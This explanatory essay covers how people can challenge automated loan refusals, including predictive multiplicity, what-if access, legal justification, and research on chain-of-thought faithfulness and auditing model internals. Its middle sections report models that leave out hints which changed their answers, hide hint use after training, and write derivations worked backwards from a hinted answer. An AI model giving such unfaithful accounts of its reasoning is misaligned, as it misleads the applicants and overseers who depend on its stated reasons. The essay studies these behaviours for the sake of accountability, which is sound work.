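Training a model involves choices that have nothing to do with lending, such as the random numbers used as starting weights. Suppose the lender trains its model again with different random numbers and gets income − 1.5 × debt, with the same threshold of 10. This formula predicts repayment just as well on past loans set aside for testing. The applicant's score is now 30 − 18 = 12, and she gets the loan. Equally good models can disagree about the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity.

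Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a measure. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 35 of them approve her. If she deserves the loan, the other 65 models are wrong about her. If she doesn't, the 35 are wrong. Either way,

chance that a model trained in this way is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares = 35%

The 35% figure describes the training process before anyone knows which model it will produce, so it isn't the chance that her refusal is wrong. If she doesn't deserve the loan, the models that approve her are mistaken and the refusal was correct. She can say that training with other random numbers would have given her about a one in three chance of approval, and that the lender has no evidence that the model it happened to use is better than those that approve her. This is a good reason for a person to look at her case again, but less clearly a reason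 to grant the loan, since the lender can reply that most of its models refuse her.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want the lender to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, since otherwise it could choose models that all refuse her. The lender should use many models. With only two, the estimate is 50% if they disagree and zero if they agree. In this example, the estimate averages about 23%, well below the true 35%.

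Nobody has to interpret any of these models, because only their decisions matter. But query access to the lender's model isn't enough, because someone also has to train or obtain the other models. So the lender must either do that itself or give a regulator its training data and method.

### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

A mistake in the file is the simplest ground for reversing a decision. A lender may hold an outdated employment status, count the same debt twice or use the court records of someone else with the same name. The mistake must be large enough to change the decision. The applicant can overturn the refusal by proving that she owes 9 instead of 12, but not by proving that she owes 11, because her score would then be only 8.

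To find out whether an error in her data affected the decision, a rejected loan applicant has to know which data the lender used and what the model would have decided with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which would let her run the model on a limited number of other inputs. If the model approves the loan with the corrected data, the lender would have to doubt its own model to uphold the refusal.

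A lender may fear that what-if access would reveal how its model works. If the lender returns scores, anyone who knows that the model uses a weighted sum of income and debt can work out the formula from three queries by changing one amount at a time. Each query reveals less about a more complicated model. The lender could limit applicants to corrections they have evidence for. They would still be able to test the effect of the mistake they are complaining about.

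The applicant may also have evidence that the model doesn't use. Suppose she has €15,000 in savings at another bank, and the lender's formula doesn't include savings. Of 100 people with her income and debt, 70 would repay. The lender's threshold is 80%, so it refuses all 100 and is wrong about 70 of them. Now suppose 40 of the 100 have savings larger than their debts, as she does, and 36 of those 40 would repay. That is 90%, so the lender should approve all 40, including her. It would then be wrong about 38 people, because 4 of the 40 would default and 34 of the other 60 would have repaid.

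Freiesleben and colleagues base this ground on the philosophical principle that people should form beliefs using all the evidence they have. They also offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the estimates are accurate. This holds for a threshold of 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender requires at least an 80% chance of repayment. It approves 100 people who each have an 85% chance, and 15 of them default. If information about their savings shows that 50 have a 96% chance and 50 have a 74% chance, the lender refuses the second group. It avoids 13 defaults but turns away 37 people who would have repaid, so it makes 39 mistakes instead of 15.

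The principle still holds when mistakes are weighted by how bad they are. A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment treats a default as four times as bad as turning away a good customer. By that measure, the extra evidence reduces its losses from 60 (15 defaults × 4) to 45 (2 defaults × 4, plus 37 good customers turned away). The evidence helps the lender and the refused applicant with savings, but it would harm some people whom the lender now approves.

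This ground is also the hardest to use. The lender probably has no model that includes savings, so the applicant has to explain why hers make repayment more likely. A student is in a similar position when a teacher accuses him of cheating based on detection software and he responds with handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Both the applicant and the student have to negotiate, and the outcome depends on whether the lender or teacher is willing to listen.

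### Whether the law gives access to this evidence

None of the three grounds for reversal requires anyone to interpret the model's internal computation. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to the evidence they need. The regulation gives people the right to express their point of view, which could include submitting new facts. Under one of its recitals, organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. If the right to an explanation covers whatever helps people understand a decision, it might include what-if access and the results of other models.

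The argument is strongest for wrong data, because the Court of Justice says the right of access must let people check that their data are correct. It is weakest for predictive multiplicity, because the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and that phrase is hard to read as covering models the lender never used to make decisions. Training dozens of these models would also cost money, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that if an organisation can't support a meaningful challenge, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

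They also assume that both sides want the right decision, which can be far from true. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing further even after a court had ruled against the company.

### Justification instead of explanation

Górski rejects technical explanations for a different reason. He thinks borrowers can't argue with them. In earlier experiments, he and others showed lawyers the output of methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. The lawyers were used to facts, arguments and evidence, and didn't know how to interpret a text in which software had highlighted some passages.

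Górski distinguishes between how people reach a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to give reasons that support her ruling, and a higher court can check whether they do, but nobody expects her to report her mood or which neurons fired. If she relies on an expert, she can't just write that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a scoring company should have to meet a similar standard. Its justification should state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and show how the decision follows from them.

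For example, the lender could tell the applicant that she earns €30,000 and owes €12,000, that its policy requires income to exceed twice the debt by €10,000, and that fewer than 80% of past borrowers below this line repaid. She could then dispute the debt figure, the statistics, or their relevance to someone with savings. A SHAP contribution of −10 for income does not give her any of these grounds for dispute.

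*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also favours requiring legally valid justifications, partly because methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought are often unreliable. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for four kinds of information: what influenced a decision, why the standards are just, what steps a person can take, and who approved the decision and supervises the approvers. Providing one kind doesn't make up for leaving out another, so feature contributions don't amount to a justification.

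A justification can be good and still have nothing to do with how the model reached the decision. In the lender's letter, the stated policy is also the formula that produced the refusal. If a neural network had produced the refusal, somebody would have to write the justification afterwards. Górski suggests that a language model could write it, constrained by a set of logical rules, though he warns that such models generate falsehoods presented as fact.

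A separate justification can even become an excuse for not disclosing how a model works. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), the court accepted that the COMPAS software's algorithm was secret. According to Górski, this was acceptable partly because there were other reasons for the challenged decision.

Judges' reasons deserve more trust because judges are expected to follow them in later cases. A judge who announces a rule and ignores it the next day can expect an appeal. A lender's justification would be worth more if the lender were held to it in the same way. If the lender told someone from the penalised postcode that income must be at least four times debt, it would have to refuse everyone below that line, and its records would show that it had approved some applicants below it.

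*Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in courts, argues that safeguards have to start during development. It proposes technical and organisational measures at that stage, so that the right to an explanation affects how people build a system as well as what they say about it afterwards.

### What explanation methods can still do

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more hopeful about explanation methods. It identifies the properties the AI Act requires of an explanation and ranks the methods by how well they match. It also treats extracting information from a model and presenting it to an audience as separate steps, so lawyers who can't use LIME's raw output might be able to use the same information if it were presented more clearly. But if that information points to an error in how the model handles similar cases, a clearer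 presentation can't show that the model made an error in the applicant's case.

A stronger reply is that people can challenge decisions on grounds other than their chance of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections, such as discrimination, and a counterfactual can be enough to support an objection of that kind. In the experiment by Wachter and colleagues, the nearest counterfactual for both black students included being white. If a lender had to admit that it would have approved an applicant of another race with the same income and debt, the rejected applicant wouldn't need to prove that she would have repaid, because the difference in treatment would itself be the wrong.

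An outside explanation would reveal discrimination only if the model used race, or another characteristic the law forbids, as an input. If the lender used an applicant's bank branch instead, it could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if she had banked at another branch. To challenge that, she would need to know who banks at each branch, and no explanation of the decision about her contains this information.

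## Whether a model's stated reasoning matches what produced its answer

A language model that refuses a loan can also write reasons for the refusal. An applicant who wants to use those reasons to challenge the lender needs to know whether they produced the decision. The lender can check a claim that different data would have changed the decision by running the model on that data. A stated reason such as "her income looks unstable" is harder to check, because it could be true and still have played no part in the decision.

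In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for four properties in written reasoning. Each step should be relevant, so that changing it can change the answer. The answer should depend on the stated reasons and not on something the text leaves out. The text should be complete, naming every important cause but not necessarily every internal step. It should also be sound, with each step following from earlier ones. The paper first describes soundness as optional, because a model can reason badly, but later lists it as a necessary condition. Soundness should be optional when explaining a decision, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include the bad step.

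### Planting a hint

Suppose a researcher adds a remark to 1,000 loan files: "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one." In 200 cases, the model approves the loan without the remark and refuses it with the remark. The researcher reads the reasoning in those 200 cases and finds that 50 mention the remark:

rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers = 50/200 = 25%

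The other 800 files don't count, because the remark didn't change the decision. Some of the 200 may not count either. If simply rerunning the model turns 20 approvals into refusals, about 20 of the changes had nothing to do with the remark, so there was nothing to mention. If all 50 mentions come from the other 180 cases, the rate is 28%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. In one, the correct option in the prompt's worked examples always had the same letter, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models justified wrong answers in detail without ever mentioning the pattern.

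Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When Chen's team trained models in settings that rewarded following the hints, the models learned to use them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

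A low rate shows that a model often leaves out something that changed its answer. A high rate is less informative, because reasoning that mentions the hint may still omit other causes. The test also requires somebody to plant a hint. If a lender's model has learned to penalise applicants from a particular postcode, a regulator has to suspect the postcode before testing whether the reasoning mentions it.

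### Twelve open-weight models

Chen and colleagues tested only two models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights and 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were statements that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model itself had chosen it before, that the question's metadata gave it as correct, that the grading software expected it, or that it came from an answer key obtained without authorisation.

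These five hints changed 10,276 answers, and by Young's main count the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. The rate could also vary widely between hints for the same model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grading software in 96.4% of cases and the professor in 24.2%.

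DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit, his standard for an acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed since the earlier test.

The remaining hint moved the target answer to the top of the list without adding any words. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the main count because a text check couldn't handle it. But it resembles a learned bias more closely than the other hints do, because a model that penalises a postcode has no sentence in its prompt telling it to. The 69.7% is therefore how often models acknowledge an influence that the prompt states in words.

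### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Someone also has to decide whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Suppose the model writes, "The branch manager wants a refusal, but I should judge this myself," and then lists reasons to refuse. This reasoning mentions the hint but not that the hint changed the answer.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to look for acknowledgements of a hint in the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases found them in 74.4% of cases. When three language models judged the cases the search had missed, the total rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 separately judged all the cases on whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and found acknowledgements in 69.7%.

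The difference between the combined method and Claude depended heavily on the hint:

| Hint | Changed answers | Search plus three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading software's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
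| An unauthorised answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of the cases. That is hardly better than chance. If each had said "yes" at random at its own rate, they would both have said "yes" in 0.973 × 0.539 of the cases and both "no" in 0.027 × 0.461, which makes 53.7% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two judges achieve:

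κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

In 883 cases, the combined method found an acknowledgement and Claude didn't. The reverse happened twice. The models' rankings also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first by the combined method and seventh by Claude's judgements, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

Young doesn't claim that any of these methods is the correct one, and recommends that researchers report a range. The appropriate standard depends on the purpose. A regulator looking for leads can use a bare mention of the branch manager, because it shows where to investigate. The applicant needs a stricter standard if she wants to cite the reasoning as an admission. If the reasoning mentions the remark but states that it was set aside, she may come to believe that the remark didn't matter.

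### Reasoning that the applicant never sees

The applicant may receive only the model's answer, not the reasoning that came before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. In GPT-OSS-120B's 819 cases, they appeared in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers.

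Young warns that a keyword search misses paraphrases. It can also produce accidental matches. The keyword lists included ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which a model might use for other reasons. The long reasoning texts had more room for such matches than the short answers, so the true gap between them may be smaller. But accidental matches can't explain why one model's answers never mentioned a hint while another's usually did. A lender that passes on only its model's final answer may be withholding the more informative text.

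### Cutting and altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same and edited the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model probably didn't need the altered part. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

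Suppose the model writes that twice the applicant's debt is 24, that her score is 6, and that it refuses the loan. A researcher deletes the sentence about the 24, and the model still refuses. It could have used the written 24 in the original run and recalculated it in the altered one, so the test doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence. Barez and colleagues call this redundancy. The same problem arose with the two units that could each apply the postcode penalty, where switching off one changed nothing.

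A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the model might never have written the edited text, and models can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar text. If deleting a sentence turns the refusal into an approval, the sentence may have contributed to the refusal, or the gap left in the argument may have caused the change. Barez and colleagues consider distinguishing these explanations an open problem.

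Some unfaithful reasoning is visible without any experiment. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the right value, 13, to reach the right answer without ever correcting the error. Anyone who follows the arithmetic can see that the 13 did not come from the written calculation. The same check would work on a loan refusal if the model wrote that twice 12 is 22 and then subtracted 24. But the check works only when the written reasoning is inconsistent, and a model can write consistent reasoning without having followed it.

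### Reasoning after the answer is settled

On easy questions, a model may settle on an answer long before its written reasoning indicates one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from unfinished reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. They also cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately, which they call forced answering. For the third, they gave the unfinished text to another language model and asked which answer, if any, the text had indicated so far.

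The study tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, while the model reading the text needed much more of the text to predict it well.

To measure this gap, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the reader's predictions improved as the reasoning went on. If the probe's accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the whole text and the reader's rises from 20% to 100%, the increases are 0.1 and 0.8, so the difference is 0.7. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the difference is zero, which means predictions from the text improve as fast as predictions from the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions.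 For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on the science questions.

The paper calls text that continues after the model is already confident "performative". For DeepSeek-R1, forced answering produced the same contrast between easy and hard questions as the probe, with differences of 0.505 and 0.010. Forced answering doesn't require reading activations, so an outsider who can interrupt the model's reasoning could repeat this part of the experiment.

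The later text can still change the answer, even when the model is already confident. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about Python 3, the probe at first pointed to an answer that would have been right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% after the model had gone through each option. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and corrected its answer, through a check that would have looked like padding if it had found no error.

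Hesitation in the text, such as a "wait", makes real uncertainty more likely but doesn't prove it. Among 522 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to recall questions, 215 had a probe confidence of at least 90% throughout. In these, the model reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others. An ordinary loan application is probably closer to a recall question than to graduate-level science, so much of the reasoning about it may come after the outcome is settled, but Boppana and colleagues didn't test such decisions.

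### Steps that look important and steps that matter

Du and colleagues measured a step's importance by making the model continue many times from before and after that step. In maths solutions by a small Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance of reaching the same final answer by more than ten percentage points.

They then trained language models to find these steps from the text. Of the steps that the stronger of these models ranked in the top 0.5%, between 55% and 60% mattered when the solution ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% mattered when it ended in a right one. An obvious mistake may be easier to recognise than the idea that made a solution work. Untrained judges did worse, and the best of them scored about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the measurements allowed. A lawyer who searches a long chain of thought for the decisive sentence can therefore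 easily pick the wrong one.

The same researchers also asked the small model about 100 real-life moral disputes in which most readers had agreed that the person telling the story was in the wrong, with and without a hint that this person was not. Adding the hint raised the share of answers agreeing with it from 37% to 95%. The share of responses containing at least one reasoning step that mattered fell from 58% to 15%, because the prompt had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began.

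In most of those responses, even a sentence that mentioned the suggestion had little effect on the answer. The sentence could still be a true report of what influenced the answer. Importance tests and perturbation tests measure whether the text helped to produce the answer, while hint tests measure whether the text reports something else that did, so reasoning can pass either kind of test and fail the other.

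### Comparing the account with the computation

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's stated reasoning with the computation they find inside it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined features that calculate a sum with others that work like a lookup table, such as those for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

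The model gave this description after it had answered, so it is a justification and not a chain of thought. It is a good justification, because the school method does give 95 and anyone can use it to check the sum. But it is a poor guide to where the model might go wrong. Someone who believes the model carries digits would expect it to add unusual numbers as reliably as familiar ones, but a method that depends on stored patterns may be less reliable when the numbers are unfamiliar.

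Another of their examples is stronger evidence against trusting written reasoning. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that used the value 0.8 and arrived at 4. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The derivation therefore omitted the hint and also misrepresented where 0.8 came from.

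Showing how the hint affected the internal computation required tracing, but an outsider could have found good evidence of the problem by changing the hint. If the model derives 4 from 0.8 when the hint is 4, and 3 from 0.6 when the hint is 3, the supposed calculation depends on the hint. However, the outsider would first have to suspect that the hint was influencing the answer.

### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

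Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's decision unless someone verifies it. They worry that many researchers treat unverified chains of thought as sufficient. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and 21.7% of the papers relied on the text as an account of the model's computation. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did.

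*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to using hint tests as evidence for this conclusion. A network does many things in parallel, and any readable account has to leave some of them out. Reasoning that omits the hint may still describe part of what happened. The researchers first repeated the usual test with three small models and found, like others, that at least 80% of the accounts did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the accounts that had omitted it.

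Replacing the reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% for one model and one hint. The researchers also altered the models' weights to make them unlearn single reasoning steps. For one model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test, whatever the hint. In these cases, the written steps were apparently connected to how the model reached its answer.

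They also asked how much of the hint's effect passes through the text. Imagine that the model writes one page of reasoning about a loan file without the branch manager's remark, and another page when the remark is there. The second page doesn't mention it. The researcher can now combine the files and pages in ways that wouldn't occur naturally:

direct effect = P(refuse | remark, old page) − P(refuse | no remark, old page)

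indirect effect = P(refuse | no remark, new page) − P(refuse | no remark, old page)

If the chance of refusal is 20% with neither change, 40% with only the remark and 70% with only the new page, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 50. Most of the remark's influence would pass through a page that never mentions it. In the real experiments with the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, so the reasoning did influence their answers.

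This is a good reply to the objection that unmentioned hints make the text irrelevant, but it doesn't help the applicant much. The new page might say that her income looks unstable, and those words might have pushed the model towards refusing. She would then argue about her income, even though the model wrote those words only because of the manager's remark. The page would leave out that remark, which would give her the best reason to complain.

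The researchers' other argument is that models often do mention the hint if they get more attempts. If c out of n accounts mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention among k accounts drawn from them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k accounts from n. If 2 of 10 accounts mention the hint, the chance of drawing at least one of those two is 20% when one account is drawn and 1 − 56/252, or about 78%, when five are drawn. For the professor's hint, one model reached almost 90% with 16 accounts. Drawing more accounts made little difference for the small models when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer.

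The researchers take the steady rise as a sign that the accounts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if a model sometimes mentions the hint, for whatever reason, the chance that at least one account mentions it rises with the number of attempts, k. A model with a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each account, on every question, would also reach about 90% after 16 attempts. An applicant usually receives one account, so the rate for a single attempt matters more to her. Repeated attempts are more useful to a regulator, who can read 16 accounts of the same case and follow up anything suspicious in any of them.

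Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions, with 36% precision and 31% recall against their own annotations. They repeated the tests that altered the reasoning or the weights, this time using only accounts with no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that faithful reasoning can leave things out, that hint tests may exaggerate the problem, and that written reasoning can be part of the computation on hard tasks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* doesn't claim that all reasoning is faithful. They still disagree about how much an account may omit, which depends on what the account is for. An account that omits the manager's remark may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether the model can do the arithmetic, but it omits too much for someone challenging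 the refusal.

Barez and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect a model's stated reasoning to be faithful, even though people also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. They say that others can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a chain of thought without any such check. Researchers may also inspect a model's activations, whereas the law and ordinary morality limit what anyone may do to find out what a person was thinking.

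### What the tests allow someone to say about one decision

Suppose the applicant learns that her file contained the branch manager's remark and that the model's stated reasoning doesn't mention it. She can't tell from the published rates alone whether the remark affected the decision, because they cover only cases where the hint is already known to have changed the answer. She also needs to know how often such remarks change decisions.

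If they change 20% of decisions, and the model mentions them only when they do, then with a rate of 70%

P(remark mattered | no mention) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

With a rate of 25%, the result is about 16%. Silence therefore lowers her suspicion from 20% to between 7% and 16%, depending on which rate applies to this model and this kind of remark. The rates vary so much between models, hints and classifiers that she would have little reason to trust either number.

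She would learn more if the lender ran her file repeatedly, with and without the remark. If the model refuses her in 18 out of 20 runs with the remark and in 4 out of 20 without it, the remark made a large difference in her case, regardless of the stated reasoning. This test needs only the kind of what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose, plus enough runs to rule out chance. It works for any factor that someone can name and remove, including one they noticed in a single line of the reasoning.

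Written reasoning is therefore more useful for raising a suspicion than for dismissing one. If it lists the applicant's postcode as a mark against her, a regulator has good reason to change the postcode and run the file again. If it lists only her debt, the lender can test that reason by correcting the debt and can report the result. But the lender can't truthfully tell her that nothing else counted, because none of these tests shows that the stated reasons are complete.

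## What access to internals adds beyond questioning the model

If a model's stated reasons may be incomplete, an auditor could examine its internals instead. But an auditor who finds a hidden rule with an internal tool might have found the same rule just by questioning the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. Finding out what internals add requires comparing auditors who use them with auditors who do the same task but only question the model.

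### Predicting decisions from ten examples

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, each to follow its own hidden rule. Each copy read a description containing ten facts, such as facts about a car, and answered yes or no. Its rule was a decision tree that used one to four of these facts. A two-fact rule might be to buy a new car if it costs less than $60,000 and a used one if it costs less than $20,000. Other copies chose films or judged whether a request broke a policy.

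A third of the copies learned only to give the decision. Another third also learned to state the true reason for it, and the rest learned to state a false reason based only on facts their rule did not use.

For each copy, an agent received ten decisions on randomly chosen cases and had to predict 90 others. The agent consisted of two language models, one that guessed the rule and one that applied it. Some agents received only the ten decisions. Others also received the copy's explanations, which the researchers obtained by starting its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. The rest received the decisions and the output of a tool that analyzes the copy's internal computation on the same ten cases.

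The tools included sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens. The logit lens turns activations from the middle of a network into words, as if the computation had stopped there. Relevance patching refines the gradient. It works backwards through the network with modified rules and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the decision.

The agents predicted this percentage of decisions correctly, with a margin of error of about two points either way:

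| What the agent received | Copies that gave no reasons | Copies that gave true reasons | Copies that gave false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Also the copy's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Also gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Also the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
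| Also circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Questioning the copies worked at least as well as any internal tool when their answers were true. When the answers were lies, using them led to slightly worse predictions than ignoring them, and relevance patching gave the best predictions. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing did not reliably improve predictions in any group.

Even when the explanations were true, almost a fifth of the predictions were wrong. A tree with four facts has 16 endpoints, so ten examples can't cover them all. The agent also saw only the first ten tokens of each explanation, which might not name every fact. For the copies that gave no reasons, predictions with every tool were more than 90% correct when the rule had one fact, but only about 57–61% correct when it had four.

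Relevance patching helped more when agents saw three example decisions instead of ten, improving predictions by about ten points for copies that gave false reasons or none. It also helped agents name the facts in the rule. Zhong and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 100% if an agent names exactly the right facts and falls for each one it misses or wrongly adds. For the copies that gave no reasons, the score was 78.4% with relevance patching and 61.6% with the examples alone. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes would benefit more from help identifying the facts in the rule than from a few extra correct predictions.

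But a program with no access to the internals or the explanations did nearly as well as relevance patching. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their votes on each new case. It scored 78.5% on the copies that gave false explanations, and about three points below relevance patching on the other two groups. Its designers knew the rule was a decision tree, and that knowledge helped almost as much here as access to the internals.

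### What the tools measured

All of these tools read the network's internals, but only the gradient methods helped. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues scored each fact from each tool's output and examined what made the scores differ. They did this for 80 of the copies that decided about cars, using the five facts with only two possible values, such as whether the car was new or used.

For relevance patching, a fact's role in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the scores, and the fact's identity accounted for 3%. For the logit lens, identity accounted for 47% and role added only 2%, so its scores mostly reflected what the text was about. If a lender's form mentions debt, such a tool may show "debt" for every applicant, whether or not the model uses it to decide.

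Relevance patching did better because, like a gradient, it measures how the output depends on each input. It uses the model's weights, but nobody has to interpret them. In Pando, access to the internals helped when the model's explanations were false or missing, but the tools meant to reveal its concepts or circuits did not help. Whether access helps is therefore a separate question from whether those tools help, although people often treat the two as one.

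The experiment also made questioning harder than usual, because the agents couldn't choose their examples. Someone who can query a model can take one car, change each of its ten facts in turn and see which changes reverse the decision. This takes 11 queries, though a price or a year may need several changes, and it provides some of the same information as relevance patching.

### A limit on what an internal signal can add

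Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can improve predictions. Suppose a broker already has some of a lender's decisions, the model's explanations for them and the next client's application. Then, for a broker who makes the best possible use of all this,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here *I* is the average further information, in nats, that the tool's output provides about the next decision. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats.

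To see why, suppose the broker puts the chance of approval at p before seeing the tool's output and at q afterwards. The broker predicts the more likely decision, so the chance of being right is the larger of p and 1 − p before, and the larger of q and 1 − q after. These two chances differ by at most the distance between p and q. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that distance to the square root of half the information gained, and averaging over all cases gives the limit.

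If a tool provides 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A broker can get almost exactly that. Suppose the broker's estimate starts at 50%, and the tool's output moves it to 60% half the time and to 40% the other half. The tool then provides about 0.02 nats, and the broker's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

More information can also improve accuracy less. Suppose the broker initially puts the chance of approval at 90%, and the tool's output moves that estimate to either 80% or 100%. The output provides about 0.075 nats, which limits the gain in accuracy to 19 percentage points. But the broker predicts approval in both cases, as before, so the tool does not improve accuracy.

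The limit is most useful when the model's explanations already let the broker predict every decision. Then I is zero, and no internal tool can improve the broker's predictions. So an experiment in which a tool finds a rule the model would have stated when asked provides little evidence about the value of access to internals.

Real auditors don't use their information perfectly. A tool can help them notice something they overlooked in the examples, or distract them, as circuit tracing may have done with the copies that told the truth. Pando's main comparison gave agents either the explanations or an internal tool, never both, so it doesn't show how much a tool adds to a true explanation.

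The researchers let an AI system, Claude Code, try 78 ways of improving the agent, including combinations of the two sources. After about 25 hours, its best version predicted only one or two percentage points more decisions correctly than relevance patching alone, and most of that gain was within the margin of error.

### When the auditor chooses the questions

A test in November 2026 gave the auditor much more freedom. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on 25 facts about each patient in a large stroke trial. Some models predicted death within six months, and others predicted death or dependency at six months. They made 24 copies, each with one flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at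 an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times by writing code that sent invented patients to the model. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, typically after 12 rounds of code and 16 minutes. The three audits of a copy always gave the same result, so it found the flaw in 23 of the 24 copies and missed only the one with the smallest reversed effect.

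Liu and Yang also let Astra use the weights of two unflawed neural networks and measured how well the formulas it wrote reproduced the networks' outputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formulas scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone. Two small networks are weak evidence, but the result suggests that weights add little when the auditor can make unlimited queries to a model with 25 inputs.

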